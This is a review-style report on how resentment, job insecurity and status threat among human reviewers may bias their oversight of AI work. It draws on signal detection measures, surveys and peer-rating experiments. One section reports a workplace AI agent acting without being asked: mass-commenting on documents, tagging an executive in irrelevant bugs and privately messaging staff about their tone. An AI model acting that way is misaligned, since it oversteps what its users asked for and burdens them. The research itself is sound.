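# Human resentment of AI coworkers and its effect on the quality of oversight

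## What reviewers of AI work do, and three ways their judgement can go wrong

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the reviewer, checks an AI system's work and has the power to change or stop the result. AI systems now draft budgets, job descriptions, code and medical readings that people used to produce themselves, so reviewing takes up a growing part of many jobs. Some reviewers may lose standing, pay or their job because of the system they check, and this probably affects how they check it. A reviewer with a grievance might reject too much, stop paying attention, or hold the AI to a standard that no colleague has to meet. Most of the evidence on these effects is indirect.

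*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented AI agent, a program that can take actions as well as write text, that handles a firm's incoming invoices. The agent reads off the vendor, amount and due date, matches the invoice to a purchase order, and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy, such as a missing order number or a price that doesn't match. It then recommends that the firm approve, reject or hold the payment. It can ask for missing paperwork on its own, but a human manager must sign before it can release the money. Similar arrangements already exist. Of the 1,261 finance and human-resources managers surveyed, 23% said that their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

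The manager in this example can approve the agent's packet, correct it or reject it. Replacing the agent's answer with another is called an override, and passing the packet to a further reviewer instead of deciding is called escalation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include these among the interventions an overseer can make, along with halting a process and, beyond the single case, retraining or redesigning the system. They treat oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to someone, and they judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

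Firms keep human reviewers partly to catch errors and partly so that someone is accountable for them. A firm can discipline, retrain or dismiss an employee, but it can't do these things to software in the same sense. One manager told Wiles and colleagues, "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI." Gaube and colleagues note that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems because technical safeguards don't remove every risk. They also warn that reviewers can add their own errors and biases, so human review doesn't guarantee a better result.

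Catching errors is hard even for reviewers with no grievance. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Over four blocks, the researchers cut the system's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The participants' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from about 81% to 58%, and afterwards only six reported without prompting that the system had got worse. The experiment did not threaten anyone's job, so a missed error is weak evidence of resentment. A study of threatened reviewers needs a comparison group that does the same task without the threat.

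### Resentment, job insecurity, status threat and rivalry

When people say that workers "resent" AI, they may mean any of several conditions that can occur separately. Resentment in the strict sense is lasting anger at an AI system, or at those who deployed it, over a loss the person feels is unfair. Job insecurity is a worker's expectation of losing their job or valued parts of it, which they may hold calmly. Status threat is the prospect of losing standing, expertise or professional identity, with or without losing the job. Rivalry is a relation in which one party's success lowers the other's rewards or standing. It does not require ill will, so a program incapable of ill will can still be a worker's rival.

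A financial controller with twenty years at the firm, a permanent contract and a reputation for spotting bad budgets can face a status threat without job insecurity. Nobody is going to dismiss her, but she will lose that reputation if the agent's drafts turn out as good as hers. A temporary clerk on the invoice desk, whose contract ends when the agent takes over, expects to lose his job but may have little status at stake. If he was already planning to leave, he may not be angry either. A third colleague, who lost the interesting half of her work a year ago, might still resent the agent even though she has nothing further to fear.

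Rivalry depends on the incentives the firm has set up. Suppose management will extend the agent's trial only if reviewers reject fewer than 5% of its drafts. Each rejection then helps protect the clerk's job, which gives him a reason to reject drafts regardless of how he feels about the agent.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, repeat earlier critics' observation that, ironically, developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and organisations then appoint those same experts to supervise the systems. This happens in parts of medical diagnostics. The appointment can threaten the experts' status, since their job becomes checking that their replacement works.

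The definitions don't establish how any of these conditions affects review. An insecure clerk might check harder to look indispensable, stop caring, or approve doubtful drafts to avoid seeming obstructive to management. A controller with a reputation to defend has a motive to find faults that only an expert would notice, which could make her reviews better as well as harsher. These are hypotheses, and a survey that measures only insecurity or only anger cannot distinguish between them.

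### Intentions that fit the role

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight of AI. They argue that a person oversees an AI system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

The reviewer needs causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, for example by holding a payment. A manager whose rejections nobody acts on has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The reviewer also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The third requirement is self-control, the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which extreme boredom or lack of sleep can destroy. Finally, the reviewer needs "intentions that are fitting for their role". In oversight this means intending to reduce risks while giving due weight to the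 interests of users and others. Someone who lacks the motivation to do the job properly, or who has conflicting interests, fails this condition even if they meet the other three. As an example of outright ill intent, Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admission system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A controller who feels threatened by an AI agent may have the authority to stop a bad budget, understand it and be wide awake, but want the agent to fail in public. She is then fully responsible for what she lets through, but her oversight is ineffective because she lacks fitting intentions.

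Fear and resentment may affect more than a reviewer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues say motivation also helps a reviewer stay attentive and gather information, so a demoralised reviewer may lose several of the conditions at once. They warn that badly designed jobs can lead people to neglect the task or to override outputs deliberately to feel "needed", a status motive that doesn't require fear of dismissal. Conflicting duties can also weaken oversight. In their hiring example, one person must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates, and these duties conflict when the only remedy for unfairness is to invite applicants who look less suitable. Accountability may also backfire, because a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may leave a wrong output alone.

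All of this is conceptual argument. Sterz and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers have unfitting intentions or how much harm results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on their conditions, acknowledges that interface designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. It suggests, however, that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

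### Separating harsh review from careless review

A log of approvals and rejections shows which documents a reviewer flagged as flawed, but not the reviewer's intentions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing such decisions with signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for judgements made on noisy evidence. The framework distinguishes between how well reviewers tell flawed work from sound work and how readily they reject work, whatever its true quality, given the evidence they perceive. This report calls the first discrimination and the second severity. The paper also extends the framework from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count a hit or a miss.

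The theory assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how wrong each document looks. It treats the impressions from sound documents as a bell curve, and those from flawed documents as a second curve of the same width, further to the right. The curves overlap because some sound documents look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine. The reviewer flags every document whose impression passes a cut-off. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the curves, is c.

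Nobody can observe the curves, but two proportions are enough to recover both quantities. Let H be the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags and F the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. With the midpoint as zero, the flawed curve has its centre at d'/2 and the sound curve at −d'/2. It follows that z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives d', and adding them gives c:

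d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the reviewer is as likely to miss a flawed document as to flag a sound one. A lower c means a harsher reviewer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), by staff of an institute developing a commercial test of AI use, applies the same two formulas to people who check AI-assisted work.

Suppose an AI agent drafts 100 documents, 20 flawed and 80 sound, and three reviewers each check all of them.

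| Reviewer | Flawed documents flagged (of 20) | Sound documents flagged (of 80) | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Harsh | 18 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Careless | 11 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The harsh reviewer is as good as the baseline reviewer at telling flawed work from sound work, but she needs less evidence to flag a document. As a result, she catches two more flawed documents and sends back eight more sound ones. Her cut-off is the better of the two if a missed error harms the firm more than four times as much as a needless rejection. A study that finds that threatened reviewers reject more work therefore hasn't shown that they review it less well.

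The careless reviewer's d' is a third lower than the baseline reviewer's, and she approves nine flawed documents instead of four. Her c is also higher, so she looks lenient, although she may not have relaxed her standards. A reviewer who judges two-thirds of the documents as accurately as the baseline reviewer and approves the rest unread has an H of 0.53 and an F of 0.07, which gives a d' of 1.58 and a c of 0.71. Skipping the reading lowers both H and F, which reduces d' and raises c.

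Spite would affect these measures differently. If the baseline reviewer starts to reject one document in ten without opening it, H rises to 0.82 and F to 0.19, while d' falls to 1.79 and c to −0.02. A resentful reviewer could therefore score as both harsher and less discriminating, so "harsh" and "careless" are better understood as ways a reviewer's judgement can shift than as types of people.

Accuracy, the share of all 100 documents judged correctly, is almost useless for telling the two reviewers apart, since the harsh one scores 82% and the careless one 83%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on AI advice, where two designs can leave people equally accurate but change how much evidence they demand. Expertise in the subject did not protect people from this shift.

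*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers' severity could change while the share of errors they caught barely changed. The reviewers were five language models, which judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task had a correct version and a version with a planted error, a known mistake inserted to test whether the reviewer catches it. The researchers kept the recommendation and evidence the same, but varied how detailed an account of the recommender's own checks came with them and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described. The models caught over 99% of the planted errors on average, with or without such an account. But as the accounts grew more elaborate, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. The study provides no evidence about human resentment, but it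 shows that a test of reviewers has to include correct work, because a model that rejected nearly everything looked excellent when judged only on the planted errors.

Many studies report other measures. Wiles and colleagues, for example, mainly score managers' review by F1, which combines two simpler quantities. Precision is the share of the reviewer's flags that are right. Recall is the share of flaws that the reviewer catches, which makes it the same thing as H. F1 is their harmonic mean:

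F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.67 for the harsh reviewer and to 0.56 for the careless one. A manager who sees only a falling F1 cannot tell whether the reviewers have become too strict or have stopped reading, and the two problems need quite different responses. Seeing precision and recall side by side helps distinguish them, because the harsh reviewer's recall rises while her precision falls, and both fall for the careless reviewer.

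F1 also depends on the share of work that is flawed. If the agent improves so that only 5 documents in 100 are flawed, the baseline reviewer's F1 drops from 0.73 to 0.43 even though H and F haven't changed, because false alarms now make up most of her flags. A firm that tracked F1 through a software upgrade could easily mistake this drop for growing resentment among its staff.

The two signal detection measures also have weaknesses. They assume that the curves have equal width and that every document is either flawed or sound, but a real budget may contain one trivial error and one disastrous one. Escalation is hard to score because a reviewer who passes a doubtful document upward has neither caught the flaw nor missed it, so researchers have to decide beforehand how to count the case. The formulas give infinite values when H = 1 or F = 0. Chen and colleagues apply the usual correction, adding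 half an item to the flagged count and one to the total, so that 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21, or 0.976. With only 20 flawed documents, the difference between catching 16 and catching 18 could easily be due to chance, so the harsh and baseline reviewers in the table would be hard to tell apart without many more documents or reviewers.

Neither measure identifies a reviewer's motive. A cautious auditor and a clerk who hates the software could both have a c of −0.22. To test whether threat makes reviewers more severe, an experimenter has to vary the threat while keeping the documents the same.

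### Source bias

A reviewer can also show source bias, which means judging identical work differently depending on whether they believe an AI or a person produced it. Experimenters create this belief with an AI label, a statement to the reviewer that an AI produced the work, whether or not it did. They then compare AI-labelled and human-labelled copies of the same documents. A difference in H or F between the two sets is source bias. If F is higher for the AI-labelled copies, the reviewer is sending back sound work because of its supposed source. If H is lower for them, the reviewer is letting more errors through because of the label.

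Pooled figures can hide the whole effect. A reviewer might treat human-labelled copies as the baseline reviewer would and AI-labelled copies as the harsh reviewer would, with half of the documents under each label. Across all the documents, H is 0.85 and F is 0.15, which gives a d' of 2.07 and a c of exactly 0. She looks nearly as discriminating as the baseline reviewer and more even-handed.

Reviewers can be biased against AI or in its favour. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* describes two opposing reactions that researchers have found: algorithm aversion, a preference for human predictions even over more accurate algorithmic ones, and automation bias, in which people may overestimate how accurate and consistent an AI is. Resentment seems likely to push reviewers towards aversion, but they can also defer to work because it is labelled as AI. In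 *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found that teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less fully if they believed that an AI had given it. Reviewers can also treat AI-labelled work more harshly without being hostile to AI. A reviewer whose firm's AI drafts have contained more errors than its human drafts has a sensible reason to check them harder, and will carry that habit into an experiment where the AI-labelled and human-labelled drafts are identical.

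## Workplace studies of job insecurity, lost status and resentment

Researchers have asked tens of thousands of workers how they feel about machines that share their work. They also recorded workers' expectations and conduct towards colleagues, but none of them measured how well workers caught an AI system's errors. Their results can still show how common it is for the people firms might appoint as reviewers to feel threatened, and whether those people are angry at the machine, at their employer or about losing control over their work. The target of their anger probably matters for oversight, because a clerk who is angry at the agent might reject its sound drafts, while one who is angry at the managers who bought it might approve a bad draft and let them take the blame.

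### Job insecurity among people who work near robots

Some of the most careful evidence on job insecurity concerns robots. *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors* (Yam, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports four main studies in three settings: US cities, Asian workplaces and families, and an online panel. The studies covered only machines with a physical body, such as welding arms, and excluded software such as invoice agents.

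One study compared the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in 185 US metropolitan areas with how often people there searched for job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed between 2010 and 2015. Areas with more robots had more searches, with a standardised coefficient of 0.23 after controlling for unemployment. Searches also rose over the five years in areas where robot numbers grew fast, but not where they grew slowly. Robot numbers had almost no relation to unemployment. These are correlations between places, and people look at job sites for many reasons, including ambition.

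An experiment in Singapore gives better evidence of cause. Students recruited 343 working parents, one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each parent one of three articles to read. Parents who read about robots' roles in business felt less secure in their jobs than parents who read about work culture, by about a third of a standard deviation. They were also more likely to choose a careers service from a list of five online services; 36 did, compared with 19 in each of the other two groups. Parents who read about advanced robots, with no mention of business uses, felt as insecure on average as those who read about work culture. Employers' use of robots seems to have worried people more than the machines themselves. The parents answered straight after reading, so the worry may not have lasted.

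The study closest to a shared workplace followed 118 engineers at a large Indian car manufacturer for ten working days. They filled in three short surveys a day, covering mood before work, robot use and job insecurity at midday, and burnout and incivility at the end of the day. Incivility meant rudeness to people, which the engineers reported by rating statements such as "Today, I put a co-worker down."

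On days when an engineer reported one point more robot use than usual, on a seven-point scale, job insecurity was 0.22 points higher. Each extra point of insecurity was associated with 0.18 points more burnout and 0.20 points more incivility by the end of the day. Multiplying these figures gives an indirect increase of about 0.04 points in each outcome for each point of robot use. But robot use was also directly associated with less burnout (−0.12) and less incivility (−0.11). Overall, burnout and incivility were slightly lower on days with more robot use, so these results do not show that robots made the engineers ruder.

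The engineers also rated their own performance. These ratings were higher on days with more robot use and had no significant correlation with insecurity. Self-ratings are weak evidence, but these don't suggest that people did worse work on insecure days. The rudeness was directed at colleagues, who presumably hadn't decided to bring in the robots, and Yam and colleagues report nothing on anger at the machines or at the firm. If insecure reviewers of AI work behave the same way, burnout might stop them reading closely and bad relations with colleagues might make them slower to escalate a doubtful case, but there is no evidence yet for either effect.

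In the last study, 400 full-time employees read either the article about robots in business or a travel article. Half of each group then wrote a few sentences on why their most important value, such as family or a sense of humour, mattered to them, an exercise psychologists call self-affirmation. The robot article raised average insecurity from 3.02 to 4.24 among employees who did not do the exercise, and from 2.83 to 3.31 among those who did. That is a large effect for a few sentences of writing, but the experiment measured only reported insecurity and did not track participants at work afterwards.

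Yam and colleagues also ran pilot studies in which algorithms seemed less threatening than robots. They published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, so this comparison is probably out of date.

### Fear of losing a job to generative AI

The largest set of figures on current software comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They surveyed 25,146 US workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. Respondents estimated the percent chance that they would lose their job because of generative AI within two years.

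The average answer was 20%, with 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. Among non-users, 53% put the chance below 5%, as did 40% of users, while one user in ten put it above 50%. Non-users answered the question only in the March 2026 wave, so the survey can't show whether their fear has grown. If the risk is the same in both years, 20% over two years is about 11% a year. That is high for a single cause, given that US workers in a 2024 New York Fed survey put their chance of losing their job for any reason over the next twelve months at 13%.

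Workers who used AI more were more fearful. Among AI users in the same broad occupation and with similar demographics, ten more hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. Workers with above-median fear were also more likely than the rest to use AI for programming (16.9% against 12.8%) and technology design (18.9% against 12.9%), and much less likely to use it for writing (33.9% against 48.5%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people learn how replaceable they are by watching the software perform a core part of their job. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. A firm that plans to cut a department may first tell its staff to use AI heavily, and a frightened worker may practise with it to stay employable. Under any of these explanations, a full-time reviewer who watches AI do her old job all day is probably among the more fearful workers.

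Hartley and colleagues compared these fears with events by testing whether occupations whose tasks a language model could speed up had fared worse than others since the release of ChatGPT. They found no statistically significant effect on moves out of employment or on job postings, except that one alternative measure of exposure to AI implied an 11% drop in postings for every ten-point rise in predicted AI use. They distrust that measure because it draws on observed use, and firms under pressure to cut costs may adopt AI first.

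They conclude that the fears "are not borne out", which seems a little strong. Their estimates are compatible with an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month for every ten-point rise in predicted AI use. The normal share is about 1.1%, so that would be an increase of a third. The postings data also stop in February 2025 and the employment data in late 2025, whereas the workers were estimating their chances over the two years ahead. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cautions that even robust findings on AI and jobs are weak signals at this stage, partly because they can change depending on which measure of AI a researcher uses.

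Hartley and colleagues did not measure anger, so their figures concern job insecurity and not resentment.

The fear is also more common among white-collar workers than among manual and service workers. In *What is Work For?* (2026), which draws on workers in the UK and the US, 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would replace their job within ten years, against 29% of manual and service workers. Firms will mostly recruit reviewers of drafts, budgets and code from the white-collar group. Among professionals, *AI as a threat?* (2025), an analysis of 72 profession-based forums on Reddit, found less concern about displacement in those who often use mathematics and problem-solving. This seems to conflict with the high fear among workers who use AI for mathematics and programming. However, the forum posts end in 2024, and AI systems have become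 much better at both since then.

### Status and professional identity

In *What is Work For?*, people who worked mainly for status or community were more worried about AI's risk to their own job than people who worked mainly for the pay. For those who care about status, much of the fear may be of losing it. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) measures loss of status or position separately from the risk to one's job, as the worry that roles like one's own will become less valued or less central.

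The best-known experiments on this kind of threat compare losing a job to a machine with losing it to a person. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) found that which one people consider worse depends on whose job it is. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes the basic scenario, in which a firm needs to cut costs and can replace its employees with either new employees or robots. Some participants judged the choice from outside, and others imagined that they were about to lose their own job.

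*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of people judging from outside preferred human replacements to robots, compared with only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job. The same reversal appeared when the researchers asked how sad, frustrated or angry people felt. The project included 11 scenario studies and surveys with over 2,000 people, and the effects also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed, according to the Technical University of Munich's summary, *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019).

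Granulo and colleagues explain the reversal by self-threat, which is close to what this report calls status threat. People compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing out to a robot hurts their sense of worth less. The same participants saw robots as the greater threat to their economic future. The firm dismisses the worker in both versions of the scenario, so anger at the employer can't easily account for the difference, which seems to depend on whether a person or a robot takes the job.

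These results are a good reason to doubt that people resent an AI system in the way they resent a human rival. But they come mostly from hypothetical scenarios, and a dismissed worker doesn't have to watch her successor, whereas a reviewer stays and compares the agent's drafts each day with what she would have written. Participants in 2019 were also unlikely to picture software that chats and writes like a colleague. Not comparing themselves with the software protected people's self-worth, and a more human manner may invite that comparison. In its summary of research by Wang, Kim and Kim (2023) on human-like robots and social comparison, the University of Hong Kong advises managers to reduce human-like features to limit job insecurity.

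Professionals also differ in what they want to protect. *Same Threat, Different Futures*, a study based on 72 in-depth interviews with physicians, distinguishes four attitudes to AI. Some doctors wanted to keep doing the analytical work, such as interpreting a case, with AI's help. Others would let AI do the analysis as long as they checked it. A third group would delegate the analysis so they could spend their time caring for patients in person, and the rest hoped to supervise AI that worked autonomously and brought care to more people. Women leaned towards doing the work themselves and men towards oversight.

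A doctor who values control over the analysis might therefore gain standing from a reviewing post, while one who values making the diagnosis herself would lose the part of the job she most wanted to keep. The study suggests that oversight could become a new basis for professional status. But the doctors were describing a future they expected, and what they say they would like to supervise is poor evidence of how well they would supervise it.

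An experiment on writing comes closer to checking AI work. In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked 400 online participants to play a journalist and produce a short article on either a teacher shortage or pineapple on pizza. Half wrote the article themselves and could then use AI to polish it. The other half entered a title and keywords, then edited the draft that AI generated. Those who wrote first felt more ownership of the article, and people who felt more ownership identified more with the creative role.

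The editors were in effect reviewers. Random assignment supports the claim that editing reduced their sense of ownership, but the link between ownership and identity is a correlation. It's unclear how this would affect their checking. An editor who doesn't feel that a text is hers might be more willing to reject it because she has less reason to defend it, but she also has less reason to read it closely. The experiment measured feelings about one short article among people who were only playing the role, and a journalist who has spent years writing her own stories might feel the loss more.

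The people a firm would naturally pick as reviewers may react worst to AI. Terry College of Business' *Are robots wrecking the workplace?* describes two other studies by Tang, who also worked on the robot studies. In one, conscientious and detail-oriented employees reacted worse to AI than their colleagues did. They were more likely to burn out, and their performance suffered. In the other, employees who were confident in their identity and value lost more self-esteem when they began to rely on AI, and their performance later fell. Tang attributes the first result to careful people and AI systems being good at the same tasks, which makes careful people feel that their role has shrunk. The result is one of the few findings that connect threat with worse work, but it concerns job performance in general. A careful employee whose own output suffers might still be good at finding mistakes in someone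 else's.

### Friction with an AI agent in the team

People who work with an AI agent every day have complaints that have little to do with losing their jobs. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that joined the chats, shared documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams at the large technology company where the researchers work. Over five months it summarised discussions, filed bugs and scheduled meetings, often without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately choosing some who liked the agent and some who didn't.

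Much of the irritation was about extra work. One night the agent mistook successive versions of a team's documents for contradictions and added a large number of comments, which the developers spent part of the next morning dealing with. It also tagged a vice-president in 16 irrelevant engineering bugs. Anyone would be annoyed by this, so the annoyance is little evidence of concern about status or job security.

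Other complaints were about surveillance and rank. The agent sent people private messages about their tone, once over a sarcastic joke it had taken seriously. One participant compared it to "big brother", and another said that people dislike being "babysat" by an agent. Some users ranked it below themselves, as a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) reports related research in which contact with highly capable robots lowered people's feeling of mastery and increased their wish for a clear social hierarchy. Putting the agent at the bottom of the team may satisfy a similar wish, but it may also be a fair judgment of an agent that tags vice-presidents in bug reports.

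People's tolerance of the agent depended heavily on whether they felt they had chosen it. A participant who felt that it had been "thrust upon us" objected to its initiative in general: "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space." People who saw the trial as their own experiment were more forgiving of the agent's failures, and one compared it to a puppy. The company had asked every team member for consent, and teams could control who received private messages, but these arrangements didn't always make people feel in control. One user who complained about the messages couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to them.

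Qadri and colleagues take this as evidence that a felt loss of control makes people less tolerant of an agent's errors. The reverse is also possible, since people who come to dislike the agent may remember its arrival as more of an imposition. The seventeen interviews can't establish which explanation is right. Some of the paper's authors also built the agent, but separate researchers ran the interviews and withheld the raw data from the builders.

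The interviews contain a few remarks about checking. One participant had learned "not to trust it" and began to ignore the agent, while another felt a need to watch everything it did. Both responses are understandable when software is unreliable, whether or not people resent it. A third noticed that when the agent replied to a request for help in the team chat, colleagues stayed silent because they assumed someone was handling it. This could be dangerous where reviewers escalate problems to a shared channel. The participant who felt a need to watch the agent also said that people take time to help a struggling junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful at once. Experiments with AI labels can test for this double standard. These are all users' own accounts, which the researchers did not compare with logs of what people had checked or missed.

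### Complaints about employers

Glassdoor, a website on which employees rate their employers, has a far larger collection of complaints. Its *Worklife Trends 2026 midyear check in* (2026) counted 63% more mentions of job insecurity by current employees in May 2026 than a year earlier. Glassdoor's economist, Chris Martin, has also analysed employees' comments about AI. According to Merchant's *Why office workers are turning against AI* (2026), 81% of these comments were positive in 2019, but by 2026 only 43% were positive and 53% were negative. HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative* notes that the 53% appeared under the heading "cons".

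Directors and more senior managers wrote about AI most favourably. Sales managers, product managers, recruiters and software engineers were also more positive than negative. The most negative occupations included insurance claims adjusters, accountants, customer service staff and IT workers. Merchant attributes the difference to power. He argues that people like AI at work if they can decide when to use it and feel safe from replacement and surveillance, and that bosses also face fewer consequences when it makes a mistake. This agrees with what Qadri and colleagues heard about control. But the occupations also differ in other ways, including how well AI does the work, and an analysis of comments can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of power.

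Software engineers are hard to reconcile with a simple link between threat and resentment. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, workers who feared displacement more were more likely to use AI for programming, yet software engineers on Glassdoor speak well of AI more often than not. Some may both fear the technology and enjoy using it.

The subjects of the complaints show most clearly where people direct their anger. Of the complaints, 20% are about AI replacing workers and another 7% are about the risk that AI will disrupt the company's whole line of business. Four other categories, which total 45% if they don't overlap, concern decisions by management: forcing staff to use AI tools (14%), neglecting the core business for AI (13%), using AI for surveillance or for communicating with workers (10%) and expecting too much of it (8%). A further 9% are about the company moving too slowly on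 AI, so a negative comment isn't necessarily hostile to the technology.

In Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026), an interviewee points out that employees can also compare their firm's public claims about AI with what they see in their daily work. The article draws on an analysis of 4,278 Glassdoor reviews that discussed AI, written by employees of large US companies. The analysts caution that their findings are associations, and because people choose whether to post reviews, unhappy employees may well be over-represented. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) suggests that some unhappy employees do more than complain.

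Some insurance claims adjusters already correct AI work. Claims Journal (2026) reports that 98% of adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 53% across all jobs. In one complaint it quotes, an employee describes spending "15–20 minutes correcting AI-generated mistakes" and blames supervisors for not verifying anything. Carrier Management (2026) attributes the hostility in insurance to fear of replacement, pressure to use AI tools, and damage to the quality of the work.

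The fear has some basis. TechSpot, citing official US figures, reports that employment in the sector fell by 21% between May 2025 and May 2026. In 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected the number of adjusters to fall by only 5% over a decade. AI may not have caused the whole drop, but an adjuster who sees a fifth of the jobs in her field disappear in a year has reason to worry.

These workers began to face job insecurity, loss of control and bad software at the same time. An adjuster who overrides the software more often than she used to may resent it, or she may have learned that its estimates are poor.

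## How rivalry distorts evaluation between people

Several experiments have found that people mark down good work by someone who might beat them. Participants judged each other's work, experimenters varied what the judges stood to gain, and a neutral expert assessed the work's quality. Experiments like these can help distinguish resentment from learned distrust, whereas an insurer's log of overrides can't show which one leads its adjusters to override the software. The rivals in the experiments were all human, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to reviewers of AI.

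### Marking down rivals for a prize

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007), 160 students stuffed envelopes for 30 minutes in groups of eight. Each student completed form letters, printed them, addressed the envelopes by hand and put the finished letters in a box. Afterwards, each student counted the envelopes in the other seven boxes and rated the quality of one random envelope from each box on a scale from 0 to 1. They wrote only participant numbers on their record sheets, so nobody could find out who had marked them down. An experimenter who acted as supervisor made the same assessments. A US Postal Service letter carrier, hired as a neutral judge, counted all the envelopes and rated how deliverable they were. Quality-adjusted output is the count multiplied by the quality rating.

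Every student earned $1 for each quality-adjusted envelope. Some groups received only this piece rate. In other groups, the supervisor alone decided which student had the highest output, and that student also won $25. In the remaining groups, students competed for the same prize, but their pay and the prize depended on the average of eight assessments, one from the supervisor and seven from peers. A student in these groups could improve her chances of winning by marking the others down.

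| Pay scheme | Envelopes per student | Quality-adjusted output, letter carrier | Quality-adjusted output, peers | Peers minus carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | +0.6 |
| $25 prize, supervisor decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 | −1.0 |
| $25 prize, peer ratings count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 | −2.0 |

Under the piece rate, students credited each other with slightly more than the carrier did, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When their ratings affected the prize, they credited their rivals with about two envelopes fewer than the carrier did, a deduction of about a fifth of the rivals' output. Students also deducted almost one envelope when the supervisor alone decided the winner, so marking a rival down couldn't earn them anything, but the evidence for this smaller deduction is weak (p = 0.09). These figures come from the 2007 working paper. Carpenter,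 Matthews and Schirm (2010) draw the same main conclusions in the published version, though its figures may differ.

A student who only wanted to win would have reported zero envelopes for everyone else. Students did this in just nine of roughly 280 assessments, so most either undercounted by less than they could have or didn't cheat at all. They undercounted systematically only when their ratings affected the prize and the rival had made more envelopes than they had. On average, they reported a rival's lead of four envelopes as a lead of three.

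Students could underrate the quality of a rival's work more easily than the quantity. When a rival had made as many envelopes as the student judging her, the student still rated the quality of her work about 0.10 lower than the carrier did if the supervisor decided the winner, and about 0.19 lower if peer ratings counted.

Dugar and Kamei (2025), in *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics*, found the same pattern among experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal. Workers in groups of three packed tomatoes for three minutes, then counted and rated each other's baskets. An expert with 14 years in the trade secretly assessed the same baskets. Each group shared 1,400 rupees, but the gap between the winner's pay and the others' varied from 200 to 800 rupees. A day's wage in the area is roughly 400 to 600. Ninety workers tried both the smallest and the largest gap, and their quality ratings were 6 points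 out of 100 below the expert's with the smallest and 20 points below with the largest. They also undercounted more with the largest gap, but only by about four tomatoes in 103, compared with one in 87 with the smallest.

In a laboratory experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch, *Sabotage in Tournaments*, people also did more to damage each other's results when the pay gap was wider, and less when the experimenters called this "sabotage". People may find it easier to give a low quality rating than a false count partly because they can regard the rating as an honest opinion.

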